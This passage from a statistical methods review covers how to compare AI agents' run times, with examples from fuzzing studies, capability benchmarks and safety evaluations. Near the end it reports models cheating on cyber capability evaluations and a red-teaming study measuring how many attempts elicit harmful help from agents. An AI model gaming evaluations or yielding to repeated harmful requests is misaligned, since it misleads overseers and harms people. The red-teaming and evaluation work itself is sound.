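Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites the 83% figure and uses the agreement between runs to study why agents fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on tasks of a given length. If it has a 50% chance on every such task, two runs on the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Data with one run per task can't distinguish these cases.

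Zhao estimates that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 121 minutes in the older of METR's two data releases. If each task carried a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, two runs would both succeed half the time on tasks of about 60 minutes. Zhao's estimate implies that this length is about 100 minutes, so GPT-5's runs agreed more often than they would under a constant risk. Zhao's main analyses found no evidence that the risk falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older release, the results suggest that the risk doesn't fall, but they depend on assumptions that Zhao could not verify. The corresponding finding in the newer release disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

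### Runs launched together

One of those assumptions is that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. Zhao warns that runs launched in one batch may violate it, because they share infrastructure or the model's outputs are nearly deterministic. To check, he grouped runs into batches separated by gaps of at least an hour between start times, then compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches.

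He found no clear sign of extra correlation. The estimate was −0.04 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.09) in the newer release and 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) in the older one. But the test was weak, detecting a true extra correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations.

A correlation that small can still matter. If an evaluator launches ten runs of A in one batch and their log times have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the ten runs provide about as much information as five independent runs. This correlation affects even a comparison on a single task, unlike the correlation caused by task difficulty. If the evaluator alternates the two systems and spreads their runs over several batches, van Elteren's test can compare A and B within each combination of task and batch, so that a slow day for the servers affects both systems in every comparison.

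## Can an evaluator keep adding runs until the answer is clear?

An evaluator can keep adding runs until the answer is clear, but only with a method that allows for repeated looks at the data. The ordinary rank-sum test allows for one look. Suppose A and B are equally fast, and the evaluator adds a batch of runs of each system and tests again whenever the result isn't significant at the 5% level. Every extra look is another chance of a false positive:

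| Looks, after equal batches | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

If two systems are identical, five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, have a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. Testing one growing data set five times gives a smaller chance because each test reuses the earlier runs. But the chance rises with each additional test, and an evaluator who keeps adding runs and testing will eventually find a "significant" difference.

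### A few planned looks

In a group-sequential plan, the evaluator fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a p-value threshold below 0.05 at each one, so that the chance of a false positive over all the looks is 5%. Of the two best-known sets of thresholds, Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look, which is 0.029 for two looks, 0.022 for three and 0.016 for five. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and ends close to 0.05. For three looks, its thresholds are 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.045.

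For A and B, with medians of 60 and 30 minutes and a log-spread of 1, a plan works like this:

1. Start from the 37 runs of each system that a single test needs.
2. Raise that number to make up for the stricter thresholds. Pocock's plan needs 11% more runs for two looks and 17% more for three. O'Brien and Fleming's needs about 2% more for three.
3. Divide the total into equal batches, rounding up.
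4. After each batch, apply the rank-sum test to all the runs so far, and stop if the p-value is at or below the threshold.
5. Stop after the last batch whatever the result.

| Plan | Looks after this many runs of each | Average if B is twice as fast | Average if they are equally fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Pocock, two looks | 21, 42 | 32 | 41 |
| Pocock, three looks | 15, 30, 45 | 31 | 44 |
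| O'Brien-Fleming, three looks | 13, 26, 39 | 33 | 39 |

The two-look Pocock plan stops at the halfway point in a little less than half of cases. On average it takes about 79 hours of running instead of 92, but it can take 104. It saves more time when the difference is larger than planned. If B were four times as fast as A, the plan would stop after 21 runs of each more than nine times out of ten.

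The O'Brien-Fleming plan adds at most two runs of each system, so it better suits an evaluator with a tight limit. It also rarely stops very early. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) notes that the boards overseeing medical trials usually don't want to stop very early for a benefit, and that Pocock came to consider his own thresholds unsuitable.

Stopping early also exaggerates the difference, because the evaluator stops early only when the observed gap is large. Under the O'Brien-Fleming plan, stopping after 13 runs requires B to win about 90% of the pairs. At a log-spread of 1, that corresponds to a ratio of medians of about 6, even though the true ratio is 2. So an evaluator who stops early should not report the observed ratio as if the number of runs had been fixed.

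The evaluator may stop early without claiming a difference, since this can't add false positives. However, adding runs after the last planned look can raise the false positive rate. A version of this method called alpha-spending lets the evaluator change when the looks happen, but the maximum number of runs must still be fixed in advance.

### Runs that haven't finished at an early look

The plan above assumes that every run in a batch has finished before the evaluator looks at the results. Even if all 21 runs of A in the first batch start at once, the slowest typically takes more than six hours. An evaluator who looks sooner will see the fast runs but not the slow ones.

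Leaving out unfinished runs can create an apparent difference between identical systems. Suppose two systems both have a median of 60 minutes and a log-spread of 1. One system's runs start at 9:00 and the other's at 11:00, and the evaluator looks at noon. Among the finished runs, the median is about 51 minutes for the first system and about 31 for the second, only because the second system's runs have had less time to finish.

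Running each system's attempts one after another has a similar effect if the evaluator stops at an arbitrary moment and drops the unfinished run. That run is more likely to be a long one, because long runs fill more of the time. For A, it will typically take 163 minutes in total, compared with 60 for an ordinary run, so dropping it would make A look faster than it is.

The simplest remedy is to give every run the same time budget and look at the results only when every run in the batch has succeeded or used up its budget. The evaluator can then rank the failures last. With a one-hour budget, a single rank-sum test needs 41 runs of each system, so a Pocock plan with two looks would have them after 23 and 46 runs of each.

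If the evaluator can't wait for every run to finish, a log-rank test must treat each unfinished run as censored at its current duration. The evaluator should then schedule looks by the number of successes instead of the number of runs, because the test's power depends on the number of successes. For a hazard ratio of 2, a single test needs about 65 successes, while a two-look Pocock plan would test after 37 successes and again after 74.

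Censoring doesn't solve the problem of crossing curves. In the earlier example with G and H, an early look covers only the minutes when G, the quick but unreliable system, is ahead. The evaluator should therefore choose the shortest budget that matters to users and let the runs reach it before stopping.

### A look after every success

An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false positive at or below 5% no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or why they stop. Ter Schure and colleagues developed an anytime-valid version of the log-rank test. It replaces the p-value with an e-value, which starts at 1 and changes each time a run succeeds.

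The evaluator first chooses a hazard ratio worth detecting, say 2 in B's favor. If five runs of each system are still going, the next success has a probability of 1/2 of coming from B if the systems are equal, and 2/3 if B's hazard is twice A's. If B succeeds, the evaluator multiplies the e-value by (2/3)/(1/2) = 1.33. If A succeeds, the factor is (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.67. More generally, with a runs of A and b runs of B still going, the factors are

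B succeeds: 2(a + b)/(a + 2b)

A succeeds: (a + b)/(a + 2b).

For the ten runs used earlier to illustrate the log-rank test, two of which the evaluator stopped early, the e-value changes like this:

| Minutes | System that succeeds | Factor | E-value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | B | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 18 | B | 1.38 | 1.85 |
| 24 | A | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| 33 | B | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| 41 | A | 0.75 | 1.41 |
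| 52 | B | 1.43 | 2.01 |
| 75 | B | 1.50 | 3.02 |
| 110 | A | 1.00 | 3.02 |

The evaluator reports a difference when the e-value reaches 20. If the systems are equal, the factors average 1 at every step, as in a fair bet. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of bets, so the chance of a false report is at most one in 20 however often the evaluator checks.

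For a two-sided test, the evaluator averages this e-value with a second one, calculated for the case where A is twice as fast. The second e-value is 0.15 here, so the average is 1.6, far below 20.

This test can require more successes than a single log-rank test. For a hazard ratio of 2 and 80% power, a rough calculation for the two-sided test gives a maximum of about 95 successes and an average of about 60, compared with 65 for the single test. The calculation assumes that the two systems keep similar numbers of unfinished runs. In the simulations of ter Schure and colleagues, which used one-sided tests, the average was about the same as for a single test or noticeably lower, except for very large differences. The test always needed more successes than O'Brien-Fleming thresholds applied after every success.

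In return, the evaluator can continue past the planned maximum. If the e-value is 8 at that point, the evaluator can add another batch of runs and continue from 8. A second laboratory can also do its own runs and multiply its e-value by the first laboratory's, even if it chose to do them because the first result looked promising. A group-sequential plan doesn't allow runs to be added in either of these ways.

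The test is also exact for small and unequal groups. Alpha-spending relies on approximations that work poorly when one system has many more runs than the other.

The guarantee can fail when runs start at different times but the evaluator measures each from its own start. Ter Schure and colleagues say that this isn't a problem if new subjects enter in large groups, because the evaluator can analyze each group separately. An evaluator comparing AI systems can therefore start the runs in batches, calculate an e-value for each batch, and multiply the e-values.

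Second, the test's power depends on the hazard ratio the evaluator chooses in advance. If the true difference is much larger than planned for, the e-value grows more slowly than it could. A variant of the test estimates the ratio from the successes so far. In a simulation planned around a hazard ratio of 0.8, the variant needed more events than the original test when the true ratio was near 0.8, but fewer when it was below 0.6.

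Crossing curves are more dangerous when the evaluator can stop at any time. With 100 runs each of G and H in the same proportions as before, the two-sided e-value would pass 20 in G's favor by the eighth minute. G's lead over those eight minutes would be real, but H would be ahead with a long enough budget.

### Confidence sequences for medians and other quantiles

An evaluator who wants to know the medians can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that is updated after every run. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any point and report the latest one. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, give a formula for the median that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. After t runs, calculate

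u = 0.72√([1.4 ln ln(2.04t) + ln(9.97/α)]/t),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The interval extends from the observed quantile at 0.5 − u to the observed quantile at 0.5 + u.

With fewer than 15 runs, u is more than 0.5 and the formula gives no interval. For A, the intervals typically compare with ordinary ones as follows:

| Runs of A | Valid at every look | Valid for one planned look |
|---|---|---|
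| 37 | 24 to 148 minutes | 40 to 90 minutes |
| 100 | 36 to 99 minutes | 46 to 78 minutes |

Comparing two systems this way takes many runs. An evaluator could calculate a 97.5% confidence sequence for each system and stop when the two intervals no longer overlap, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. But for A and B, the intervals typically wouldn't separate until each system had about 240 runs. The method is more useful for reporting how long each system takes than for detecting which is faster.

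Howard and Ramdas also give a confidence band for the whole run-time distribution, so the evaluator can choose which quantile to report after seeing the data. After 100 runs, the band extends 27 percentage points above and below the observed cumulative distribution, compared with 14 for a band that is valid only if the evaluator checks the results once.

Their methods need only a ranking of the runs, not numerical values, so a run that doesn't succeed within a shared budget can count as slower than every success. The evaluator must still add the runs in the order they started, because adding them as they finish would put the fast ones first.

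An evaluator comparing several systems can also use the same intervals to choose which one to run next. Howard and Ramdas's algorithm looks for the option with the highest value at a chosen quantile. It repeatedly samples the apparent leader and its closest rivals until their intervals separate. In simulations with ten options, it needed at most a fifth as many samples as earlier methods. For run times, the evaluator would look for the lowest value instead, since shorter is better.

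### Stopping when an estimate settles

Some researchers choose the number of runs adaptively without a significance test. *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov, 2026) builds on a 2025 method for randomized optimization algorithms. That method does some initial runs of one algorithm on one problem, sets aside outliers, and measures the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the remaining results. It then adds runs until the skewness is close enough to zero. The method roughly halved the total number of runs and usually gave the right number, but in some cases its estimate was off by 5% to 25%. Researchers could discover these errors only after doing all the runs.

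The 2026 study trained classifiers to flag the unreliable estimates earlier. It used 50 runs of each of 11 algorithms on each of 240 problem instances, or 132,000 runs in total. The researchers tried 132 combinations of algorithm, outlier rule and skewness threshold. For 64 of them, they found a classifier that met their standard, which included catching more than 80% of the unreliable estimates.

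The stopping rule from Gjorgjieva and colleagues examines one algorithm at a time and is meant to stabilize an estimate of its performance, measured by solution quality instead of speed. The rule doesn't control false positives, and they give no error rate for comparing two algorithms.

The rule would also work badly for run times. Log-normal times with a log-spread of 1 have a true skewness of about 6, so a sample with a skewness near zero would be unrepresentative. Taking logarithms makes the distribution symmetric, but ten runs would then have a skewness within 0.2 of zero about a quarter of the time by chance.

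An evaluator who only wants to correct a bad guess about the log-spread has a simpler option. Partway through, they can re-estimate it from the runs so far, without checking which system is ahead, and recalculate the number of runs needed. This has little effect on the false-positive rate, because the evaluator learns almost nothing from the spread about which system is faster.

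## How do capability evaluations compare times, and do they use enough runs?

Many capability evaluations use too few runs to compare run times on a single task. Three, five or ten runs of each system are common. If the log-spread is 1, ten runs of each can reliably detect only a fourfold or larger difference in medians. With three runs of each, the rank-sum test can't detect a difference of any size.

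The longest record of such comparisons comes from fuzzing, which searches for software bugs by feeding a program random inputs that may make it crash. Like an AI agent, a fuzzer behaves differently on every run and may find nothing before its budget runs out. Fuzzing researchers call each run a trial.

### Thirty trials can be too few

Klees, Ruef and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers (*Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, 2018). In 17 of them, the researchers didn't say how many trials they had run, and the context suggests it was one. In 12 of the other 15, they reported no measure of how much their results varied.

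Klees and colleagues then ran their own comparison of AFL, a popular baseline in earlier papers, and AFLFast, a newer fuzzer built on it. They usually ran 30 trials of each fuzzer, with each trial lasting 24 hours. On a program called nm, one trial of AFL produced just over 1,200 crashes and one trial of AFLFast produced about 800. Over 30 trials, however, AFLFast had the higher median, with about 1,250 crashes compared with about 400 for AFL.

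Even with 30 trials of each fuzzer, some comparisons were inconclusive. On gif2png, a program that converts images, AFLFast had a median of 51 crashes and AFL a median of 39, but the rank-sum test gave a p-value above 0.05. The fuzzers may still differ. By Noether's formula, 30 trials of each give 80% power only if one fuzzer wins at least 71% of pairs, so the test could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

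Those figures are numbers of crashes after 24 hours, not times. Comparing the time to the first crash in the same trials might have shown a difference between the two fuzzers. After 13 hours, AFLFast had produced nearly 40 crashes on gif2png, while AFL's median was still zero.

The length of the trials can reverse the result. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm, starting from three sample files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0. After 24 hours, AFL was ahead, with a median of 14 crashes to AFLFast's 8. The p-values were about 0.0001 or less both times, so the reversal wasn't due to too few trials. The order depends on the time limit, as it does whenever two run-time distributions cross.

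### Five trials or fewer

In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) later examined 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. In 55% of them, the researchers used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment. In 63% they used no statistical test, and in 73% they gave no measure of uncertainty. All 55 teams that named their test used the rank-sum test, and 22 of them (15% of the whole sample) applied it to five trials or fewer.

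Schloegel and colleagues illustrate the danger of too few runs with two hypothetical fuzzers, each run three times. One covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 units of code, and the other covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The gap between the two groups is about a hundred times the variation within either, but the rank-sum test can't show a significant difference at the 5% level, because its p-value can't fall below 0.10 with three runs of each.

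They recommend at least ten trials, or a number taken from a power analysis, and warn that detecting small improvements may require far more. They also recommend replacing the rank-sum test with a permutation test or a bootstrap test. With three trials, a permutation test doesn't help, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, the same as the rank-sum test's. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed results with replacement, can give a much smaller p-value, but only by treating three observations as the whole distribution.

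Schloegel and colleagues repeated the evaluation of DARWIN, a fuzzer whose paper had won an award. DARWIN covered the most code on nine programs, but its lead was statistically significant on only four of them.

They also found four papers in which the new fuzzer had time to prepare before its timed run but its rivals did not. More trials can't correct this bias. The same bias would arise if only one agent could index a code base before timing began.

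### Time to find a bug

Researchers in only 20 of those 150 papers measured the time to find a particular bug. Most compared how much code the fuzzers covered or how many bugs they found. Those who measure times have to account for trials that never find the bug, and survival methods can do this.

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, put 118 known bugs back into seven programs so they could record when a fuzzer triggered each one. They ran seven fuzzers on each program ten times for 24 hours and ten times for a week, which took 200,000 processor hours. For each bug, they estimated a Kaplan-Meier curve of the time a fuzzer took to find it. They used the rank-sum test only to compare the number of bugs found.

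The results depended heavily on the time limit. In the 24-hour trials, the fuzzers triggered 43 bugs, but 19 of these took more than 20 hours on average to trigger. The fuzzer honggfuzz was faster than MOPT-AFL in the 24-hour trials, but in the week-long trials MOPT-AFL triggered 11 more bugs after the first day, and honggfuzz found none of them.

Ten trials give only a rough curve. If five of the ten find a bug within 24 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 19% to 81%.

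In *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods of choosing which input a fuzzer should alter next. They ran ten 72-hour trials of each method on each program. To decide which method found a bug fastest, they compared the times using the restricted mean and the log-rank test.

Schoenfeld's formula implies that ten trials of each method can detect a hazard ratio of at least about 3.5 if every trial finds the bug, or at least about 6 if only half do. Some of the differences were this large. For example, one method found one bug in 3.3 hours on average, while the three versions of Luo and colleagues' own method took 14.3, 33.4 and 33.8 hours.

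The overall ranking was much closer, with two methods each fastest on 11 bugs and a third fastest on 10. With 13 methods, there are 78 pairs to compare for every bug. If all the methods were equally fast, testing every pair at the 5% level would give about four false positives per bug. Schloegel and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether any of the fuzzers differ, and only then comparing pairs.

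### A study of time to success in language models

Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, asked five language models to write programs that solve physics and optimization problems with quantum algorithms. Each run had up to ten turns. On each turn the model wrote a program, and the test software ran it and compared its answer with one from a conventional solver. If the answer was wrong, the model received the program's output and tried again. In half of the runs it also received the correct answer.

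The study covered five families of problems, with four instances of each. Each model attempted each instance ten times with each kind of feedback, so there were 400 runs per family. The number of turns until the first success is a run time counted in steps, and the success rates are points on its distribution:

| Problem family | Succeeded on turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model (interacting spins) | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
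| MaxCut (dividing a network) | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model (particles and fields) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Fermi-Hubbard model (electrons in a solid) | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Baresi and colleagues used the rank-sum test to compare each model's success rate on turn 1 with its rate by turn 5 and by turn 10. They also compared the duration of turn 1 with the time to the first success. These tests measure the effect of extra turns, so they don't show whether one AI system is faster than another.

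The direction of both differences was certain in advance. A run that succeeds on turn 1 has also succeeded by turn 10, so the success rate by turn 10 can't be lower. The time to the first success includes turn 1, so it can't be shorter than turn 1. A single run that first succeeds after turn 1 proves that repeated attempts raise the success rate and take longer. It is more useful to estimate how many more runs succeed and how much longer they take, with confidence intervals.

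A non-significant result is especially easy to misread here. Baresi and colleagues report that the extra time was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.11) or Qwen3-Coder-480B (p = 0.41), and they call GPT-5.2's time overhead "more contained". GPT-5.2's overhead may well be small, but a test with little power could also produce its high p-value.

### Forty runs or four?

The published p-values suggest that the tests of success rates had very little power. If a model never succeeds on turn 1 and succeeds on only one of the four instances in later turns, a rank-sum test comparing the four turn-1 success rates with the four later rates gives a p-value of 0.45, using the usual normal approximation. With later successes on two instances, the p-value is typically 0.19, and with three it is 0.07. All three values appear in the published results, so each test apparently compared four success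 rates with four, although each set of rates came from 40 runs.

This would explain a strange result for the Schwinger model. The success rate rose from 0.5% to 9% (from about 2 runs in 400 to 36), but the increase wasn't significant for any of the five AI models. Baresi and colleagues take the weaker results on the harder problems as a sign that feedback helps less with deep numerical errors. The success rates support that, but the lack of significance is probably due to the test.

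The loss of power would also matter in a comparison of two AI systems. Suppose one system succeeds in 20% of its runs on every instance and the other in 50%. Comparing 40 runs of each system would detect the difference about 80% of the time. An exact rank-sum test on four success rates per system would detect it only about 40% of the time, because the result is significant only if all four of the better system's rates are higher than all four of the other's.

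The loss can be much larger for run times. Suppose B is twice as fast as A on every instance, and the log-spread is 1 both between runs of the same instance and between the instances' typical times. A rank-sum test that reduces each instance to one average would detect the difference only a few percent of the time, since a hard instance slows both systems. Van Elteren's test, which compares runs within each instance, would detect it about 80% of the time with the same 40 runs of each system.

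Pooling all 40 runs of each system into a single ranking is safe here because both systems have ten runs on every instance. But it reduces statistical power, because three-quarters of the pairs compare runs on different instances.

None of these methods supports a conclusion about other instances of the same problem. Such a conclusion would rest on only four observations, one per instance, and a signed-rank test on four differences can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125.

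The hardest families also produce too few successes. If two models each succeed in 9% of 40 runs, they have about seven successes between them. By Schoenfeld's formula, which is only a rough guide with so few successes, the smallest hazard ratio this comparison could detect is about 8.

Other evaluations of language-model systems spread their runs over more tasks. Mendez-Mendez used up to 50 problems per domain, Lamberti used 36 tasks, and ClawBench has 153.

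### What three, five and ten runs can detect

The table gives the smallest ratio of median run times that an exact rank-sum test can detect with 80% power on a single task, and the test's power to detect a twofold difference. Both figures assume log-normal run times and no censored runs.

| Runs of each system | Smallest ratio, log-spread 0.35 | Smallest ratio, log-spread 1 | Power for a ratio of 2, log-spread 0.35 | Power for a ratio of 2, log-spread 1 |
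|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4 | 98% | 26% |

Token counts typically have a log-spread of 0.35 when one agent repeats one task. At that spread, ten runs of each system are reasonable for finding a twofold difference, and five are borderline. At a log-spread of 1, which is possible when the servers are erratic, five runs of each would miss a twofold difference about nine times out of ten.

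A t-test on the log times can give a significant result with three runs of each system. But it reaches 80% power only when the ratio of medians is at least about 2.9 for a log-spread of 0.35, or about 22 for a log-spread of 1. It also relies on the log times following a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that.

Three runs per task are much more useful when there are many tasks. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the HarnessTax evaluation averages three attempts per task on samples of 30 tasks, while the guidance for MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, is to use at least three runs. With three runs of each system on 30 tasks, van Elteren's test could detect a ratio of about 1.2 at a log-spread of 0.35 and 1.6 at a log-spread of 1, if the ratio were the same on every task. The same data would be nearly useless for deciding which system is faster on any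 one task.

### How many runs do agents' scores need?

The best-known power calculations for AI agents are for scores, not run times. Their run counts don't apply to run times, because the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation between runs, and that ratio can be very different for times. The calculations do show how much results can vary between runs with identical setups.

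Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times on 500 software tasks. Each configuration's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. A team that ran each agent only once could therefore easily mistake a two-point difference due to chance for an improvement.

Because of this variation, they call for about 9 passes through the benchmark per agent to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, the rule of thumb for comparing two means gives 16 × 1.5²/2² = 9 and 16 × 1.5²/1² = 36.

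Ten passes were more than enough to detect larger differences. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point at each. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% at one temperature and 63.8% at another, and ten passes at each weren't enough to tell these rates apart.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first ran each pairing of a coding agent and a model three times. They used the averages to choose three agents for closer study, but acknowledge that three runs were too few to rank the agents reliably. Telling their agents apart on a single task would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

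They also tested a planned upgrade to a larger model from the same family, using 152 scored runs of the larger model and 156 of the smaller. The larger model's average score was higher by about seven standard errors, so it was almost certainly better. But in a random pair of runs, one from each model, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. Detecting a win probability of 0.72 takes about 27 runs of each model, according to Noether's formula.

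### Are more runs worth the cost?

Agent runs are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for their 60,000 runs, or about 430,000 tokens per run. At that rate, 36 passes through the 500 tasks would take about 7.7 billion tokens for each agent. They accept that their advice makes evaluation more expensive, but argue that without enough runs nobody can tell progress from noise.

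Klees and colleagues point out that wrong conclusions also do harm. Practitioners may choose a tool that isn't the best for them, and researchers may build on an advantage that came from an arbitrary choice of settings. This argument is strongest for results that many people will use, and weaker when a team is making a decision it can easily reverse.

Some runs are also cheap. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that one job costs $0.08 per run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, when both use the same model. At those prices, 113 runs would cost about $9 with pi and $210 with Claude Code. An agent that works for hours on a more expensive model could cost far more.

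They also argue that a team may not need a ranking. Choosing the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, raised the typical score by 0.0081. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, so a team gained almost as much from making three attempts with any one pairing as from switching from the worst pairing to the best.

The same reasoning applies to speed. If a team starts three runs of A at once and stops when the first succeeds, its median wait falls from 60 minutes to 26, assuming a log-spread of 1. That is less than the 30 minutes for a single run of B. However, the team pays for three runs and needs a reliable way to recognize a success.

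## How do safety evaluations compare times to success, and what can their run counts show?

Safety evaluators rarely test which of two systems reaches a dangerous result sooner. They usually report how many runs succeed or how far the runs get, often from ten runs of each system. Ten runs can show that a system can do something, but comparing two systems with ten runs each reliably reveals only very large differences.

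### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

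Fisher's exact test compares two such counts. The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. If the two were equally capable, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts. One model or the other would then have at least six of them 37% of the time, so the p-value is 0.37. With GPT-5.5 at three successes, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine out of ten for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

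If the true success rates are 60% and 30%, ten attempts per system will detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 42 attempts per system, or nearly 50 with Fisher's test, which is conservative when counts are small. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 as roughly $85, so 42 attempts with that model would cost about $3,600.

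AISI says that the newer checkpoint produced stronger results than the earlier one, but doesn't claim that 6 out of 10 is significantly better than 3 out of 10. The stronger results include the first completion of a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint, which had never finished Cooling Tower, also had ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone and 0.07 for an exact test that combines both simulations. This is suggestive evidence that the newer checkpoint succeeds more often.

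One success is enough to prove that a model can finish Cooling Tower, so that claim needs no significance test. But the success must be genuine, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but does not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. Because AISI has only two of these simulations, it estimates how fast capabilities are growing from a larger set of shorter tasks.

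### What the curves of steps against tokens add

AISI also plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These averages include the progress made in failed attempts, which a count of full completions leaves out. An evaluator with each attempt's results could rank the attempts by steps completed and break ties by tokens used. With ten attempts per model, a rank-sum test on that ranking has 80% power if one model's attempt ranks higher in at least about 84% of pairs, where each pair has one attempt from each model.

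The shaded band around each curve runs from the worst attempt to the best, though readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. More attempts tend to widen the band, because they are likelier to include extreme results, but they narrow a confidence interval for the average. For three older models, AISI had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If step counts follow a bell curve, the band from 15 attempts is typically about three times as wide as the 95% confidence interval for the average, while the band from five is slightly narrower than the interval. The band may therefore shrink at 10 million tokens even though the average has become less certain.

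The number of tokens a model needs to reach a chosen step is a run time. AISI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with marginally fewer tokens on average than any other model. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Each model had ten attempts, too few to reliably detect a run-time ratio below about 1.6 even at a log-spread of 0.35, so the marginal lead at step 7 could easily be chance.

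The average curve doesn't show how long a typical attempt takes to reach a step. If half the attempts are stuck at step 3 and the other half have reached step 11, the average is step 7, although no attempt is near it. To compare times, the evaluator needs the token count at which each attempt reached the step. Attempts that never reached it can be ranked last or treated as censored in a log-rank test.

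AISI considers its comparison on the simulations weaker evidence than its results on many shorter tasks. It also points out that the curves can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Success rates were still rising at AISI's largest token budgets, so the models' ranking at 100 million tokens could change with a larger budget.

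### Attempts until the first harmful help

Some researchers treat a safety failure as an event with a measurable time. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, counted how many attempts an automated tester needed before an AI agent carried out a harmful task. They worded each of 44 harmful tasks four ways, giving 176 requests, and allowed up to ten attempts per request. They treated a request as censored if all ten attempts failed.

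| Model | Requests that succeeded within ten attempts, in English |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% |

For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fewer than half the requests succeeded, so the study can't measure a median number of attempts to success. Talokar and colleagues instead plot the share of requests that have succeeded after each attempt, estimated with the Kaplan-Meier method. They summarize each curve by adding up its ten heights. For example, if three of four requests succeed, on attempts 1, 3 and 8, and the fourth never does, the sum is the average of 10, 8, 3 and 0, which is 5.25. A higher number means the model gives harmful help sooner or more often. The models' order stayed the same whether the tester had a few attempts or all ten.

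They also estimated how the chance of success per attempt changed when the tester used each of six languages other than English, with a separate baseline for each harmful task. Of the 18 hazard ratios relative to English, five had a 95% interval that excluded 1. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. If language made no difference, about one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance.

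GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages, but its interval for the Hindi hazard ratio is 0.98 to 1.95, which is compatible with both no effect and almost twice the hazard. An interval that wide implies that the study could reliably detect only hazard ratios of about 1.6 or more.

The published margins of error for the success rates are about what 176 independent requests would give, but four wordings of one task are not independent evidence about other harmful tasks. If results for the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and GPT-5.1's margin would grow from about 7 percentage points to nearly 12.

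### Steps until an agent gives in

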